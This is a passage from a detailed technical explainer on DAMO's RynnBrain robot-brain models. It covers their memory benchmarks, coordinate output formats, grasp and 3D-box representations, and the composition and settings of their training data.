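| Desk Organization, hard | 0 | 55 | 0 | 75 |
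| Distribute Tableware, easy | 34 | 92 | 28 | 95 |
| Distribute Tableware, medium | 0 | 61 | 0 | 62 |
| Distribute Tableware, hard | 0 | 78 | 0 | 75 |
| Table Bussing (not trained), easy | 90 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Table Bussing (not trained), medium | 0 | 71 | 0 | 90 |
| Table Bussing (not trained), hard | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Multi-turn training raises the 8B's average score over all twelve rows from 23 to 75 and the 30B's from 25 to 84. On the hard version of Desk Organization, the 30B goes from 0 to 75. Without the history, the 30B averages only two points more than the 8B, so a larger model doesn't make up for its absence.

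Individual rows are less reliable, because DAMO repeated each test only five times. For example, the multi-turn 8B did better on the hard desk than on the medium one, although the two tests use the same instruction in different scenes.

The gain is too large to be chance, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the history is responsible. The multi-turn model receives earlier pictures and written steps, and it was also trained on whole tasks. Testing it without the pictures, and again without the written steps, would separate these effects.

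Using a reliable human hand also avoids a problem that real robots would have. If the planner writes "put the red pen in the holder" and the robot arm drops the pen, the history still contains that step, so the planner has to detect from the new picture that the pen is on the desk.

RynnBrain-Plan also makes little use of the ability to locate things in earlier frames. In the planner's conversational training data, DAMO marked positions only in the last frame of each turn. This works for a desk that stays in view, but it doesn't teach the planner to send a robot back for something it saw in another room. For that, DAMO would have to combine the history of steps with the base model's recall of earlier frames, and the four tabletop tasks don't test that combination.

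The arm controller has even less memory. The February version of RynnBrain-VLA receives only one past view, a picture taken at the start of the step. It needs this picture because the planner's coordinates refer to it. Once the arm moves or covers the object, the same coordinates could land on something else in the new image. In the input format that Li and colleagues give for the 1.1 controller, the only images are current ones.

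### A test of recall

QAEgo4D tests whether a model can answer questions about what happened earlier in a first-person video. Dang and colleagues illustrate RynnBrain's abilities with a typical question of this kind, about where the camera wearer put a steel container. The answer is "on the table", but the model can't work this out from the last frame if the wearer has since walked away.

DAMO's training made almost no difference to the score. RynnBrain-8B scored 43.9 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44.0, while the 30B-A3B versions of both models scored 47.3. RynnBrain-2B also scored 43.9, so the 8B model did no better than the 2B. Another robot model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, scored 46.9.

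This result is disappointing for a model whose training was meant to improve memory, especially since DAMO trained it on QAEgo4D data, which should have given it an advantage over Qwen3-VL. Li and colleagues also include QAEgo4D in the training of RynnBrain 1.1, but leave it out of the cognition tests they report.

The test has two weaknesses. Models answer in their own words and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, which is less exact than checking a box or a multiple-choice letter. The recordings also average about eight minutes, so the 512-frame limit leaves roughly one small frame per second. Details needed for some answers may be lost at that stage, and training can't recover them. Because both models face the same limit, it could hide a real improvement.

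RynnBrain does improve on Qwen3-VL when the task is to find the right frame and draw a box in it. On the grounding part of RynnBrain-Bench, the 8B model scored 81.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.8. The clips are short and come from DAMO's own indoor recordings, and the questions use the answer format RynnBrain was trained on. Together, the two results suggest that DAMO's training made the model better at locating things in a video but not at remembering what happened in it.

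### The claims in the publicity

Some publicity for the February release presented RynnBrain as the first model to give robots spatiotemporal memory. In *Alibaba Unveiled Open-Sourced Embodied Foundation Model for Robotics*, Liu more modestly claims "precise spatiotemporal understanding" and doesn't say the model was first.

The claim is wrong in its broad form. ETPNav, a 2024 navigation system that Dang and colleagues include in their comparisons, builds a map of places and the connections between them as the robot moves. ReMEmbR, presented by Anwar and colleagues the same year, stores descriptions of what a robot saw with the time and its position, so a user can ask the robot where it saw something and it can drive there. Qwen3-VL already had part of even the narrower ability to name a frame and a box within it, as its score of 62.8 shows. DAMO may have a better case for the combination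 of affordance points, areas and movements in video within one open model, though that claim is about the model's range of abilities.

DAMO also claims that a robot can resume an interrupted task. This might work because the dialogue history could contain the steps completed before the interruption. However, none of the planning tasks that Dang and colleagues describe includes an interruption. The planner sorts food, tidies a desk, hands out tableware or clears a table, and works on that task until the end.

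A convincing test would stop the planner halfway through the desk task, give it a different job and then tell it to continue. Moving a pen in the meantime would keep the planner from simply following its old list. Comparing the result with an uninterrupted run would show how much the interruption hurts performance. The test should also report how long the second job lasted, because pictures from both jobs share the limited space in the context window.

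Dang and colleagues list trajectories among the things that memory should represent. In RynnBrain's answers, a trajectory is a proposed path of up to ten points for a hand or an object, not a record of how it has moved. When asked to move chopsticks from a container to a metal rack, for instance, the model uses memory to help it find the chopsticks in frame 2 and the rack in frame 5, then draws the proposed path in frame 2.

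### Other ways to remember

A robot that works all day needs a way to choose what to keep. One option is to store objects instead of frames. ConceptGraphs (Gu et al., 2023) uses images with depth measurements to build a scene graph. This graph lists objects, their positions and the relations between them, such as a lamp standing on a table. If each object takes 50 tokens to describe, 1,000 objects take 50,000 tokens, whether the robot has been filming for an hour or a week.

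A scene graph contains only what the software detected when building it. If the graph lists only "sponge", it doesn't include the brand name, but RynnBrain can read the name from an old frame if the frame is sharp enough. Scene graphs also need accurate camera positions, and they go out of date when someone moves an object.

Navigation results give some evidence of how frames compare with a map. On R2R, a test of following directions through unfamiliar buildings, Dang and colleagues report that RynnBrain-Nav-8B reached the goal in 58.6% of attempts and ETPNav in 57.0%. RynnBrain-Nav used a single ordinary camera, whereas ETPNav used panoramic images, depth and measurements of the robot's movement. This is a good result for frames, but it doesn't isolate the memory design, because RynnBrain-Nav also has a much larger and newer language model. The routes are also short, so the test barely measures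 the advantage a map has over a long working day.

Retrieval keeps many observations outside the model and selects a few for each question. ReMEmbR searches its stored descriptions by meaning, time or place. MemER, from Sridhar and colleagues (2025), stores images instead. A planner based on Qwen2.5-VL selects key frames as the robot works and later receives them along with the most recent frames. MemER did better than the earlier methods in their comparison on three manipulation tasks that required minutes of memory.

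This approach would suit RynnBrain well because the model can use pictures from any time and can already choose a key frame. The evaluation budget allows 81 frames at 640 by 480. For an eight-hour recording, 81 well-chosen frames at that size would be more useful than 512 small ones taken almost a minute apart. However, if the search misses the one frame with the keys in it, the model has no way to find them.

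A robot can also keep recent frames in full and compress the older ones. StreamVLN (2025) does this for navigation, with a short window for the latest observations and a reduced set of tokens for the rest. DAMO adopted StreamVLN's conversational data format for RynnBrain-Nav, but Dang and colleagues don't mention adopting its compression. Qwen-RobotNav, Alibaba's other navigation model, lets developers adjust how much observation history it receives, so they can provide more for a long route and less when it must react quickly. This setting controls the amount of history, but the old observations to keep still have to be chosen.

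Dang and colleagues seem to expect RynnBrain to work alongside a separate memory component. They intend it to be the brain of a future robot system, and in their outline of that system they list "memory modules" separately from the brain.

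## How does it say where something is?

RynnBrain writes positions in the same stream of text as its words. Its answer about the pillow is `<affordance><frame 7>, (347, 369)</affordance>`. The outer tags show the kind of position, and the text between them gives the frame the model has chosen and the coordinates. For a single picture, the model leaves out the frame number.

RynnBrain gives positions as part of its ordinary output, so they can appear in the middle of a sentence. Dang and colleagues show a planning step in which the robot should pick up an object with its left arm. The sentence contains a point to grip, (870, 390), and a box around the object, from (851, 358) to (890, 601). The robot's software can extract both, check that the point lies inside the box and reject the step if it doesn't.

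### The five kinds of position

RynnBrain has tags for five kinds of position. All use the scale from 0 to 1000, measured from the top left corner of the picture.

| Tag | Geometry | Example | What the example marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Two opposite corners of a box | Frame 2: (81, 352), (206, 470) | A pair of black chopsticks |
| Area | A set of points | Frame 5: (834, 695), (934, 733), (736, 572) | A metal rack to put them on |
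| Affordance | One point | Frame 7: (347, 369) | Where to lift the pillow |
| Trajectory | Up to ten points, in order | Frame 2: (258, 404), (306, 354), (413, 406), (501, 465) | A path for moving the chopsticks |
| Grasp pose | Four corners of a tilted rectangle | (441, 339), (456, 374), (412, 330), (403, 287) | How to grip a bottle by its neck |

A box includes everything between its corners. A box around a pillow contains mostly pillow, but the centre of a box around a chair can fall in the gap between the legs. A robot that is going to touch the object therefore needs the affordance point as well.

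RynnBrain marks an area with points on a surface rather than an outline, so its answer doesn't show how far the free space extends. When a user asked for several points on the empty part of a toilet lid, RynnBrain answered (890, 371) and (890, 370), which are practically the same spot. RynnBrain-Bench scores an area by the share of predicted points that fall inside an outline drawn by annotators, so an answer like this can get full marks. In planning steps, DAMO's prompt asks for only one point per area. An area therefore suggests where to put something down, but the robot still has to work out whether the object fits.

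A trajectory is a line drawn on one frame, with no timing and no height above the tabletop. It can also be inconsistent with other positions the model gives. The chopsticks path in the table starts at (258, 404), but the model's box around the chopsticks in the same answer ends at 206. An arm that followed the path exactly would start beside the chopsticks. The format doesn't require the path and the box to match, because the model writes each as a separate piece of text.

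### From coordinates to pixels

To find a point in the picture, the robot's software divides each coordinate by 1000 and multiplies it by the width or height in pixels. In a frame of 1280 by 720, the pillow's affordance point is at

(347 / 1000 × 1280, 369 / 1000 × 720) ≈ (444, 266)

One step on the scale is 1.28 pixels across and 0.72 pixels down. If the camera's view is two metres wide at the distance of the pillow, one step across is two millimetres, which is precise enough for most housework.

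The picture is usually the tighter limit, because each visual token covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. For RefSpatial-Bench and ShareRobot, which require precise pointing, Dang and colleagues enlarged small pictures to at least 1,024 blocks. A 640 by 480 picture normally has 300 blocks. After enlargement, each block covers about 17 by 17 original pixels, so the model has less to infer about where the target lies within a block.

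The coordinate scale RynnBrain inherits from Qwen3-VL is useful when a robot's software shrinks the frames of a long recording, because resizing a frame doesn't change the coordinates. The pillow is at (347, 369) whether the model receives the frame at 640 by 480 or 256 by 192 pixels.

The scale has the same number of steps horizontally and vertically, whatever the picture's shape. In a 1280 by 720 frame, 100 steps cover 128 pixels horizontally but only 72 vertically, so a line at 45 degrees on the scale is at about 29 degrees in the picture. Software should convert coordinates to pixels before measuring distances or angles.

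### Choosing a number like a word

Many object detectors have a separate output layer that calculates coordinates as continuous numbers, and training penalizes each number more the further it is from the correct value. RynnBrain instead picks coordinates from its vocabulary, the same way it picks a word like "pillow". Dang and colleagues describe this as turning spatial prediction into a classification problem.

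The model therefore needs no extra parts, and one training objective covers words and positions. It also handles ambiguity better than a detector trained to minimise squared error. Suppose the centres of the two patterned pillows on the example sofa are at 347 and 747 across, and the instruction doesn't make clear which one to lift. The detector does best by predicting the average, 547, which is bare sofa. RynnBrain can give each pillow a probability of one half, choose one, and then write its vertical coordinate.

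The disadvantage is that the training objective takes no account of distance. For each token, the loss is

loss = −ln P(correct token)

Suppose the correct horizontal coordinate is 347 and, for simplicity, each number is a single token. One model gives 347 a probability of 0.2 and 348 a probability of 0.8. Another also gives 347 a probability of 0.2 but gives the remaining 0.8 to 900. Both have a loss of 1.61, although the first model's most likely answer is about one pixel off in the 1280-pixel frame and the second's is 708 pixels off. The squared errors of these answers, in coordinate units, would be 1 and 305,809.

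The model can still learn which numbers are close together, but only from many examples. Annotators rarely click on exactly the same spot, so similar pictures in the training data have slightly different coordinates, and the model learns to spread probability over neighbouring values. DAMO trained only RynnBrain-CoP on closeness directly, using reinforcement learning that gives higher rewards for affordance points and paths closer to the annotated ones.

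### New tokens or ordinary digits?

The available evidence suggests that RynnBrain writes positions as numbers from 0 to 1000 in ordinary digits. Dang and colleagues write that they "introduce discrete coordinate tokens", in contrast to models that treat positions as free-form text. Their wording could mean instead that DAMO added 1,001 new entries to the vocabulary, one for each number.

RynnBrain probably writes locations as ordinary text rather than with new tokens made for the purpose. The sample prompt on Alibaba DAMO Academy's model card for RynnBrain 1.1-9B gives the desired tags and coordinates as plain text. The sample code then removes all special tokens, such as the markers that end an answer, before it prints the result, so the tags and coordinates would be lost if they were special tokens. They could still be new vocabulary, because a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into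 tokens) can contain added entries that aren't marked as special. But Dang and colleagues also describe the points they pass to the arm controller as text, and for some benchmarks they ask the model for coordinates in JSON, a common data format, or as a plain list. Qwen's tokenizers normally split numbers into single digits, so 347 is most likely three tokens: 3, 4 and 7.

When the model predicts a coordinate one digit at a time, the loss partly reflects distance, because nearby numbers such as 347 and 348 often share their first digits. But 399 and 400 are adjacent and have no digit in common, while 347 and 947 are 600 apart and differ in only one digit.

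Digits also make answers longer. With brackets and commas, a point takes up about ten tokens, so a ten-point trajectory takes about 100. At the speeds estimated earlier for a robot's onboard computer, generating them would take at least two seconds on the 2B model and nine on the 8B.

If the coordinates are ordinary digits, DAMO's format uses text that Qwen3-VL could already produce. In that case, DAMO contributed the tags, the kinds of position they cover and, most importantly, the examples that train the model to fill them in correctly.

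### The same notation in questions

Users can mark objects in their questions with the same tags, which is useful for objects that are hard to name, such as one of five identical chairs. In one example, a user marks one object in frame 2 and another in frame 3 and asks which is higher. The robot's software can also insert one answer into the next question. For example, it can ask for a box around the pillow, then ask which direction the object in that box is in.

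Questions about direction need a viewpoint. When the robot turns or moves, the distance between two chairs stays the same, but their direction and distance from the robot can change. RynnBrain-Bench therefore separates egocentric questions, which ask where things are relative to the robot, from questions about the room itself. Egocentric questions use the last frame as the viewpoint, as DAMO's training prompts do, even if the user marks the object in an earlier frame.

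In the example with the answer "10 o'clock", the user marked the object in frame 5 with a box from 459 to 696 across, so it was almost straight ahead then. Ten o'clock is 60 degrees to the left, so the camera must have turned or moved since frame 5. The coordinates in the question only identify the object, so the model has to work out how the camera moved from the other frames.

Clock directions are also coarse. Each hour covers 30 degrees, so "10 o'clock" could be anything from 45 to 75 degrees to the left. A robot can still use the direction to turn until the object comes into view, then take a new picture and get a precise point from it.

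Some questions use a viewpoint the camera never had. For example, where would the telephone be for someone standing by the window and facing the keyboard? The answer is to the front right. Coordinates in a frame are of little help here, because the model has to work out how the room is laid out from that person's position.

### What a point in a picture leaves out

A robot needs seven numbers to grip an object with two fingers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. An affordance point gives only two, which fix a line of sight from the camera but not the distance along it.

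The camera's intrinsics show how much this matters. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, (*cₓ*, *cᵧ*) the centre of the picture and *Z* the distance in front of the camera, a point at pixel (*u*, *v*) lies at

*X* = (*u* − *cₓ*) × *Z* / *f*  and  *Y* = (*v* − *cᵧ*) × *Z* / *f*

If a camera has a focal length of 900 pixels and an image centre at (640, 360), the pillow's pixel, (444, 266), corresponds to a different point at each distance. If the pillow is one metre away, the point is 22 centimetres to the left of the camera's axis and 10 centimetres above it. If the pillow is three metres away, the point is 65 centimetres to the left and 31 centimetres above. The arm can't reach for the pillow until something else, such as a depth camera, supplies the depth, *Z*.

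Li and colleagues leave the missing parts to the controller. It has to determine the depth, the gripper's direction of approach and how wide the gripper opens, while avoiding collisions and staying within the movements the arm can make. The February RynnBrain-VLA receives camera pictures and the state of the arm but no separate depth measurement, so that controller has to learn all of this from demonstrations. A team with a different robot could use a depth camera and conventional motion-planning software instead.

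### From grasp rectangles to contact points

In the February models, a grasp pose has four corners, which represent the gripper's position, its rotation in the picture and its opening. RynnBrain 1.1 replaces the corners with a contact point at the centre of the grip and the angle of the line between the two fingers.

One of Li and colleagues' reasons is that four corners contain redundant numbers. A tilted rectangle needs only five values (two for the centre, two for the sides and one for the angle), but the model has to output eight, which must be consistent with each other. The bottle example in the table shows how this can go wrong. The diagonals of a rectangle cross at their midpoints, and this remains true when the 0–1000 scale stretches the picture. In RynnBrain's answer, the midpoints are (426.5, 334.5) and (429.5, 330.5), so the corners don't form a rectangle, whatever the frame's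 shape. The error is small, but the robot's software has to decide which rectangle to use.

Li and colleagues also argue that a grasp rectangle has no natural size. An object's edges determine the size of its box, but the size of a grasp rectangle depends on the gripper and on the habits of the people who made the dataset. The usual measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the overlap of two shapes by the total area they cover. If a model gets the centre, angle and opening exactly right but draws the rectangle twice as deep as the annotator did, the IoU is only 0.5.

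Most objects can also be held in several ways. If the annotator marked one end of a broom handle and the model chooses a spot further along, the rectangles may not overlap, even though both grips would work. RynnBrain-8B scored 26.6 on Cornell-Grasp and 14.1 on VMRD-Grasp, the two grasping tests that Dang and colleagues used. If Li and colleagues are right about the measure, these low scores may partly reflect good grips that differ from the reference, but they could equally reflect bad grips.

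The new format is easier to write and depends less on a particular gripper, but it contains less information. The rectangle indicated roughly how far to open the fingers, whereas now the controller has to estimate the object's width. A point and an angle supply three of the seven numbers needed for a grip, leaving the depth, two approach angles and the finger opening to be determined.

Li and colleagues show contact points only through examples from the 9B model and report no score. They explain that no standard measure exists and that scoring by distance from a single reference point would penalise other valid grips. In the examples, the model picks the handle of a mug, chooses a different grip when the mug is upside down, and finds suitable places on thin objects and boxes. These choices are sensible, but selected examples don't show how often the model fails.

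DAMO could have reduced this difficulty. RynnBrain-Bench already scores an affordance point by its distance to the nearest annotated point, which allows for more than one right answer. Much of the contact-point training data comes from simulated grasps, so DAMO could also have kept some objects out of training and tried the predicted grips on them in a simulator, using a fixed rule to fill in the missing numbers. Counting how many objects the gripper lifted would show whether the grips work.

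### Boxes in three dimensions

The 2B and 9B models of RynnBrain 1.1 can also estimate some of the missing depth. They use the nine-number boxes described earlier, which give an object's position, size and rotation.

Working out an object's distance from a picture requires the camera's intrinsics, because the object's size in the picture depends on the lens. An object of width *W* at distance *Z* appears *f* × *W* / *Z* pixels wide, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 900 pixels, a pillow half a metre wide and two metres away appears 225 pixels wide. With a focal length of 450 pixels, the same pillow would appear that wide at one metre. The intrinsics alone aren't enough, because a pillow twice as wide and twice as far away would look the same size. The model also has to rely on clues such as the usual size of pillows and the furniture around them.

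Li and colleagues tested both models on SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor scenes, using average precision at a threshold of 15% (AP@15). This measure combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 15% of the volume the two cover together. The table also includes Qwen3-VL's results at the same threshold, taken from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*.

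| Model | AP@15 on SUN RGB-D |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 32.5 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33.8 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-2B | 34.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 39.4 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-9B | 41.12 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER | 48.3 |

The 9B model does well for its size. It beats a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model but scores seven points below Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's model for robots. The 2B model is only half a point ahead of Qwen3-VL-2B, even though DAMO added a lot of 3D training data. These comparisons are approximate because the prompts may have differed. They also don't show how much DAMO's training helped, because RynnBrain 1.1 starts from Qwen3.5, and Li and colleagues give no 3D scores for Qwen3.5 when discussing the results.

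On WildDet3D-Bench, which covers a much wider range of objects, the 2B scored 17.36 and the 9B 23.44, compared with 22.6 for WildDet3D, a specialised detector. Matching a specialist is impressive for a general model, but DAMO had trained both the 2B and the 9B on about a million pictures from the WildDet3D project's own dataset. SUN RGB-D is a better test of how well the skill transfers, because Li and colleagues don't list it among their sources of 3D training data.

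A threshold of 15% is also lenient for a robot arm. If the predicted box has the right size and rotation but is shifted sideways by a fraction *d* of its width, the IoU is (1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*). This stays above 0.15 until *d* reaches 0.74. A box for the half-metre pillow could therefore be 37 centimetres off and still count as correct. That is accurate enough for driving towards the sofa but not for gripping the pillow. To grip it, the robot would still need a depth camera or a controller that corrects its aim as the arm approaches.

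RynnBrain predicts contact points and 3D boxes from a single picture, so it can't use its video memory directly for either. But a robot could first ask RynnBrain which frame shows the pillow, then send that frame alone and ask for a 3D box. The box gives the pillow's position relative to the camera. The robot can convert that into a position in the room if its software recorded where it took the frame.

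## What was it trained on, and how?

DAMO trained RynnBrain on 19.89 million samples. Each sample contains a picture or video, a question or instruction about it, and the answer the model should give. DAMO calls this stage pretraining, although it starts from a finished Qwen3-VL model. Dang and colleagues sort the samples into four categories.

| Category | What the samples ask for | Samples | Share |
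|---|---|---|---|
| General | Descriptions and answers about ordinary pictures and videos | 4.80 million | 24% |
| Cognition | Answers about objects, space, quantities, text in scenes and first-person tasks | 7.67 million | 39% |
| Localization | Boxes, areas, affordance points, trajectories and grasps | 7.26 million | 37% |
| Planning | The next step of a manipulation task | 0.16 million | Under 1% |

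The general samples come from public collections such as LLaVA-Video and ActivityNet. DAMO includes them to preserve the model's broad abilities. The largest groups of cognition samples cover first-person tasks (2.77 million) and space (2.5 million). Nearly half of the localization samples are for locating areas, such as a free spot on a table.

### DAMO's own data and public data

DAMO produced about 4.6 million of the samples itself, or 23%. The counts in the next table come from Dang and colleagues' descriptions of each dataset, and the totals in the last column come from their summary of the mixture. For object and spatial understanding, the number of public samples is the total minus DAMO's samples.

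| Kind of sample | Made by DAMO | From public datasets | Total in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object understanding | 712,000 | about 390,000 | 1.10 million |
| Spatial understanding | 1,127,000 | about 1.37 million | 2.50 million |
| Counting | 42,000 | 222,000 | 0.30 million |
| Text in scenes | 978,000 | none | 1.00 million |
| First-person tasks | none | 2.77 million | 2.77 million |
| Object localization | 300,000 | 900,000 | 1.20 million |
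| Area localization | 454,000 | 2.42 million | 3.37 million |
| Affordance localization | 482,000 | 260,000 | 1.13 million |
| Trajectories | 513,000 | 13,000 | 0.56 million |
| Grasps | none | 1.3 million | 1.00 million |

The samples about text use public videos, but DAMO added the labels and questions. The planning samples are missing from the table because Dang and colleagues don't say how many come from public robot datasets and how many from DAMO.

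Some counts in the summary differ from those in the descriptions. The summary lists 3.37 million area samples and 1.13 million affordance samples, while the descriptions account for only 2.88 million and 0.74 million. For grasps, the description has the higher number, perhaps because the summary counts images instead of samples. DAMO processed about 995,000 grasp images, and many yielded more than one sample. The other gaps have no obvious explanation. Using the counts from the descriptions would lower localization's share of the mixture from 37% to 35%, so the discrepancies have little effect on the overall balance.

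### Questions about objects

For questions about single objects, DAMO used indoor videos it had recorded from a first-person view. Qwen2.5-VL, the generation before Qwen3-VL, listed the objects in each video, such as a sofa, a lamp and two pillows. Grounding DINO 1.5, a detector that searches for whatever a phrase describes, drew a box around each object in key frames. SAM2 then outlined the object's pixels and followed it through the other frames. If all three models worked correctly, DAMO had a box for each object in every frame that showed it.

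DAMO keeps at most two objects of the same kind per video, so a dining room with twelve chairs doesn't produce twelve nearly identical sets of questions. Qwen2.5-VL then writes questions and answers about each marked object's colour, shape, function and other properties, and people remove the bad ones. Reading the 712,000 pairs that remain would take about 2,000 hours at ten seconds each. A small team could manage that, but writing the pairs by hand would take many times longer.

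Mistakes carry forward through such a chain. If each of the three programs handled 95% of objects correctly, and their errors were independent, only 86% would get through without an error. The people at the end can delete a question about the wrong pillow, but they can't add an object that Qwen2.5-VL failed to list, so the training data lean towards objects that existing models already recognise.

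Qwen2.5-VL is also older than the model it helps to train, so its answers probably contain little about wood or fabric that Qwen3-VL hadn't already learned. The boxes and tracks are more useful because they connect a question to a particular object in a particular frame.

DAMO used the same tracks to make 300,000 samples for finding objects. Qwen3, a language model, wrote the object descriptions, and people filtered these samples too. Some descriptions simply name the object's category or position, while others describe a situation and leave RynnBrain to work out which object is meant. DAMO's model card for RynnBrain 1.1-9B has an example like the second type, which asks for an appliance that can heat food quickly and gives a bounding box as the answer.

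### Measuring a room from video

Questions about distance and height need measurements that a language model can't reliably supply, so DAMO obtained them by reconstructing rooms from its own recordings. MASt3R-SLAM compares overlapping views to estimate where the camera was at each moment and where the visible surfaces lie, producing a point cloud, a large set of 3D points. DAMO then projected the objects' outlines into the cloud to identify which points belong to, for example, a sofa or a table.

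The point cloud may be tilted, because the software has no information about which way is up. DAMO finds the floor with RANSAC, a method that repeatedly fits a plane through three random points, counts how many other points lie close to it, and keeps the plane with the most. If 30% of the points lie on the floor, the chance that three random points all do is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so about 170 attempts give a 99% chance of picking three floor points at least once. DAMO then rotates the cloud until the floor is level, so that an object's height is its distance above the floor.

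With the room measured, a program fills in templates. In the example with the answer 1.02 metres, the question marks one object in frame 0 and another in frame 2. Dang and colleagues don't publish the reconstruction behind it, but the following positions, in metres, would give the same answer:

- First object: (0.40, 1.10, 0.45)
- Second object: (1.20, 1.65, 0.76)

The differences along the three axes are 0.80, 0.55 and 0.31, so the distance is

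√(0.80² + 0.55² + 0.31²) = √1.0386 ≈ 1.02 metres

The program puts the two boxes and their frame numbers into the question and "1.02 meters" into the answer.

One reconstruction can yield many samples. A room with 30 objects has 435 pairs, and each pair allows questions about distance, relative height and size. DAMO made 855,000 samples from video and 272,000 from images this way, without anyone measuring by hand. But the 435 distances all follow from the positions of the same 30 objects, so they contain much less independent information than 435 unrelated distances would.

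They also share errors. A video from an ordinary camera doesn't fix the scale of a room, because a room twice as large looks the same if the camera moves twice as far. MASt3R-SLAM has to estimate the scale using what it learned from other scenes. If its estimate is 10% too large, the objects in the example are really 93 centimetres apart, and every other distance in that room is also 10% too long. Questions about which of two objects is nearer would still have the right answers. Dang and colleagues don't report checking the reconstructed distances against measured ones.

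### Reading text in a scene

DAMO relied more on human annotators for the text data. It took first-person videos from three public collections (Ego4D, Charades-Ego and EPIC-KITCHENS), used a program called GoMatching to locate text in them, and cut them into clips of 3 to 15 seconds. For each of the 85,324 clips with text, annotators recorded the text, its location, the frame where it first appeared and the frame where it was clearest.

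DAMO turned these labels into 978,000 questions, an average of 11 per clip. It used templates to generate 722,000 of them, including questions about what a label says or when it appears. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the other 256,000, phrased as a person doing a task might ask them. In one example from Dang and colleagues, the question is which brand of sponge to use for cleaning up, and the answer is "vileda". DAMO filtered GPT-5.2's questions to remove any that could be answered without looking at the video. Otherwise the model could learn to guess a well-known brand from the wording.

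It makes sense that people supply the facts that are hard to get automatically and software turns each fact into several questions. The answers also depend less on another model's output than those in the object data, where Qwen2.5-VL lists the objects and writes the answers.

In about 85,000 of the text samples, roughly one per clip, the model must give a frame number and coordinates. DAMO classified these samples as cognition data, but they also give the model practice in choosing a key frame.

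### Many pictures, few videos

The training data has far fewer video samples for the positions a robot needs when it acts. DAMO had people label about 6,000 video segments for each of three tasks (areas, affordance points and trajectories). A language model wrote the instructions, and annotators marked the answers.

| Task | Human-labelled video segments | DAMO's still-image samples | Public samples |
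|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 6,000 | 448,000 | 222,000 video and 2.2 million image |
| Affordance | 6,000 | 476,000 | 260,000 |
| Trajectory | 6,000 | 507,000 | 13,000 |

The training data for affordance points includes about 80 of DAMO's still images for every labelled video segment. The 8B model used batches of 1,024 samples. If samples were drawn at random, fewer than one batch in three would contain a labelled affordance video.

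The model can learn to place a point from still images, but it needs video samples to learn which frame to choose. For example, a picture of a cupboard can train it to point at the handle, but not to search 40 frames for the one that shows the cupboard.

Other tasks probably fill part of the gap. The text data contain 85,000 samples in which the model must choose a frame, and the public area data contain 222,000 video samples. If RynnBrain's object training lets it find the frame with the cupboard, it can then apply what it learned about handles from still images. This should work well when the clearest view of an object is also the best one for acting on it, but less well when, for example, a chair hides the handle in the clearest view of a drawer. Only the 6,000 affordance segments directly train the model to tell the clearest view from the best one for acting.

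DAMO presumably labelled so few segments because video is expensive to label. An annotator can mark a handle in a picture within seconds, but for a video they have to watch the segment, compare frames and then mark the point. Even so, 6,000 segments is few compared with the 85,324 text clips that DAMO paid people to label.

The grasping data contain no video. They come from Grasp-Anything, a public dataset of tabletop scenes in 416-by-416-pixel images. DAMO kept only the highest-scoring grasp for each object and converted it into the four corners of a rectangle. A spoon that a gripper could hold at either end therefore has only one correct answer in training. Li and colleagues later saw the same problem in how grasps are scored.

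For variety, 40% of the grasp instructions name the object, 30% also describe the scene, and 30% give a task.

### Planning steps with positions

The 160,000 planning samples train the model to write the next step of a task. They come from two public collections of robot recordings, AgibotWorld and Open X-Embodiment, and from DAMO's own material. An in-house DAMO model splits each long recording into short actions, and people check the result.

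A request to tidy up a sink, for instance, might be split into picking up a cup, putting it on the rack and wiping the basin. DAMO adds the positions each sub-task requires. Picking up the cup needs a box around the cup and an affordance point on its handle, while putting it down needs a point in a free area of the rack. The input is the video up to that moment and the overall request, and the correct answer is one sentence containing the action and its coordinates.

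DAMO added these positions to randomly selected frames, which takes less work than marking whole recordings. But because the frames are chosen at random, some may show the object poorly, for example if the robot's arm covers it.

Planning samples make up under 1% of the mixture, but the localization samples also train most of what a grounded step requires. A model that can already mark a cup, its handle and a free spot on the rack mainly has to learn which step comes next and how to combine the parts in a sentence. The 160,000 planning samples can't cover a wide range of tasks, though. Each one also contains only one step, so the base model gets no practice in keeping track of its own earlier steps. DAMO added that practice later, when it trained RynnBrain-Plan.

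### Loss and learning rates

RynnBrain learns all of these tasks with the same token-by-token loss as its coordinates. For an answer of *L* tokens, the losses add up to

ℒ = −Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁, V),  summed over *i* = 1, …, *L*

where V is the picture or video. Picture tokens are inputs, so the model doesn't have to predict them. DAMO skips them when it calculates the output probabilities, which saves a lot of memory. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 entries, so storing a score for every entry at 10,000 picture tokens would take 3 GB at two bytes per score.

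The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. DAMO chose the rates after pilot experiments on a small part of the data.

| Setting | 2B | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Learning rate of the vision encoder | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Samples per step | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Share of training used to warm up | 3% | 3% | 3% |

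The learning rate rises gradually during the warm-up, which avoids large, erratic changes to the model's weights at the start. In the 2B model, the vision encoder changes more slowly than the rest, perhaps because DAMO wanted to protect what the encoder had already learned.

One pass through the data takes about 38,800 steps for the 2B model and 19,400 for the 8B. DAMO used AdamW, an optimizer that usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. If every step moved a weight in the same direction at the full rate, it could move by about 0.19 in the 2B model but only 0.04 in the 8B. Real weights move much less because the steps partly cancel out, but the settings still allow the 2B to move about five times as far from Qwen3-VL as the 8B, so DAMO's data may affect each size differently.

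### Dividing the work among GPUs

DAMO trained RynnBrain on many GPUs. Each one processes part of the batch, and they combine their results before the next step. The samples differ greatly in length, from a single picture with a short answer to a long video with a detailed description. If one GPU gets several long videos, the others have to wait for it.

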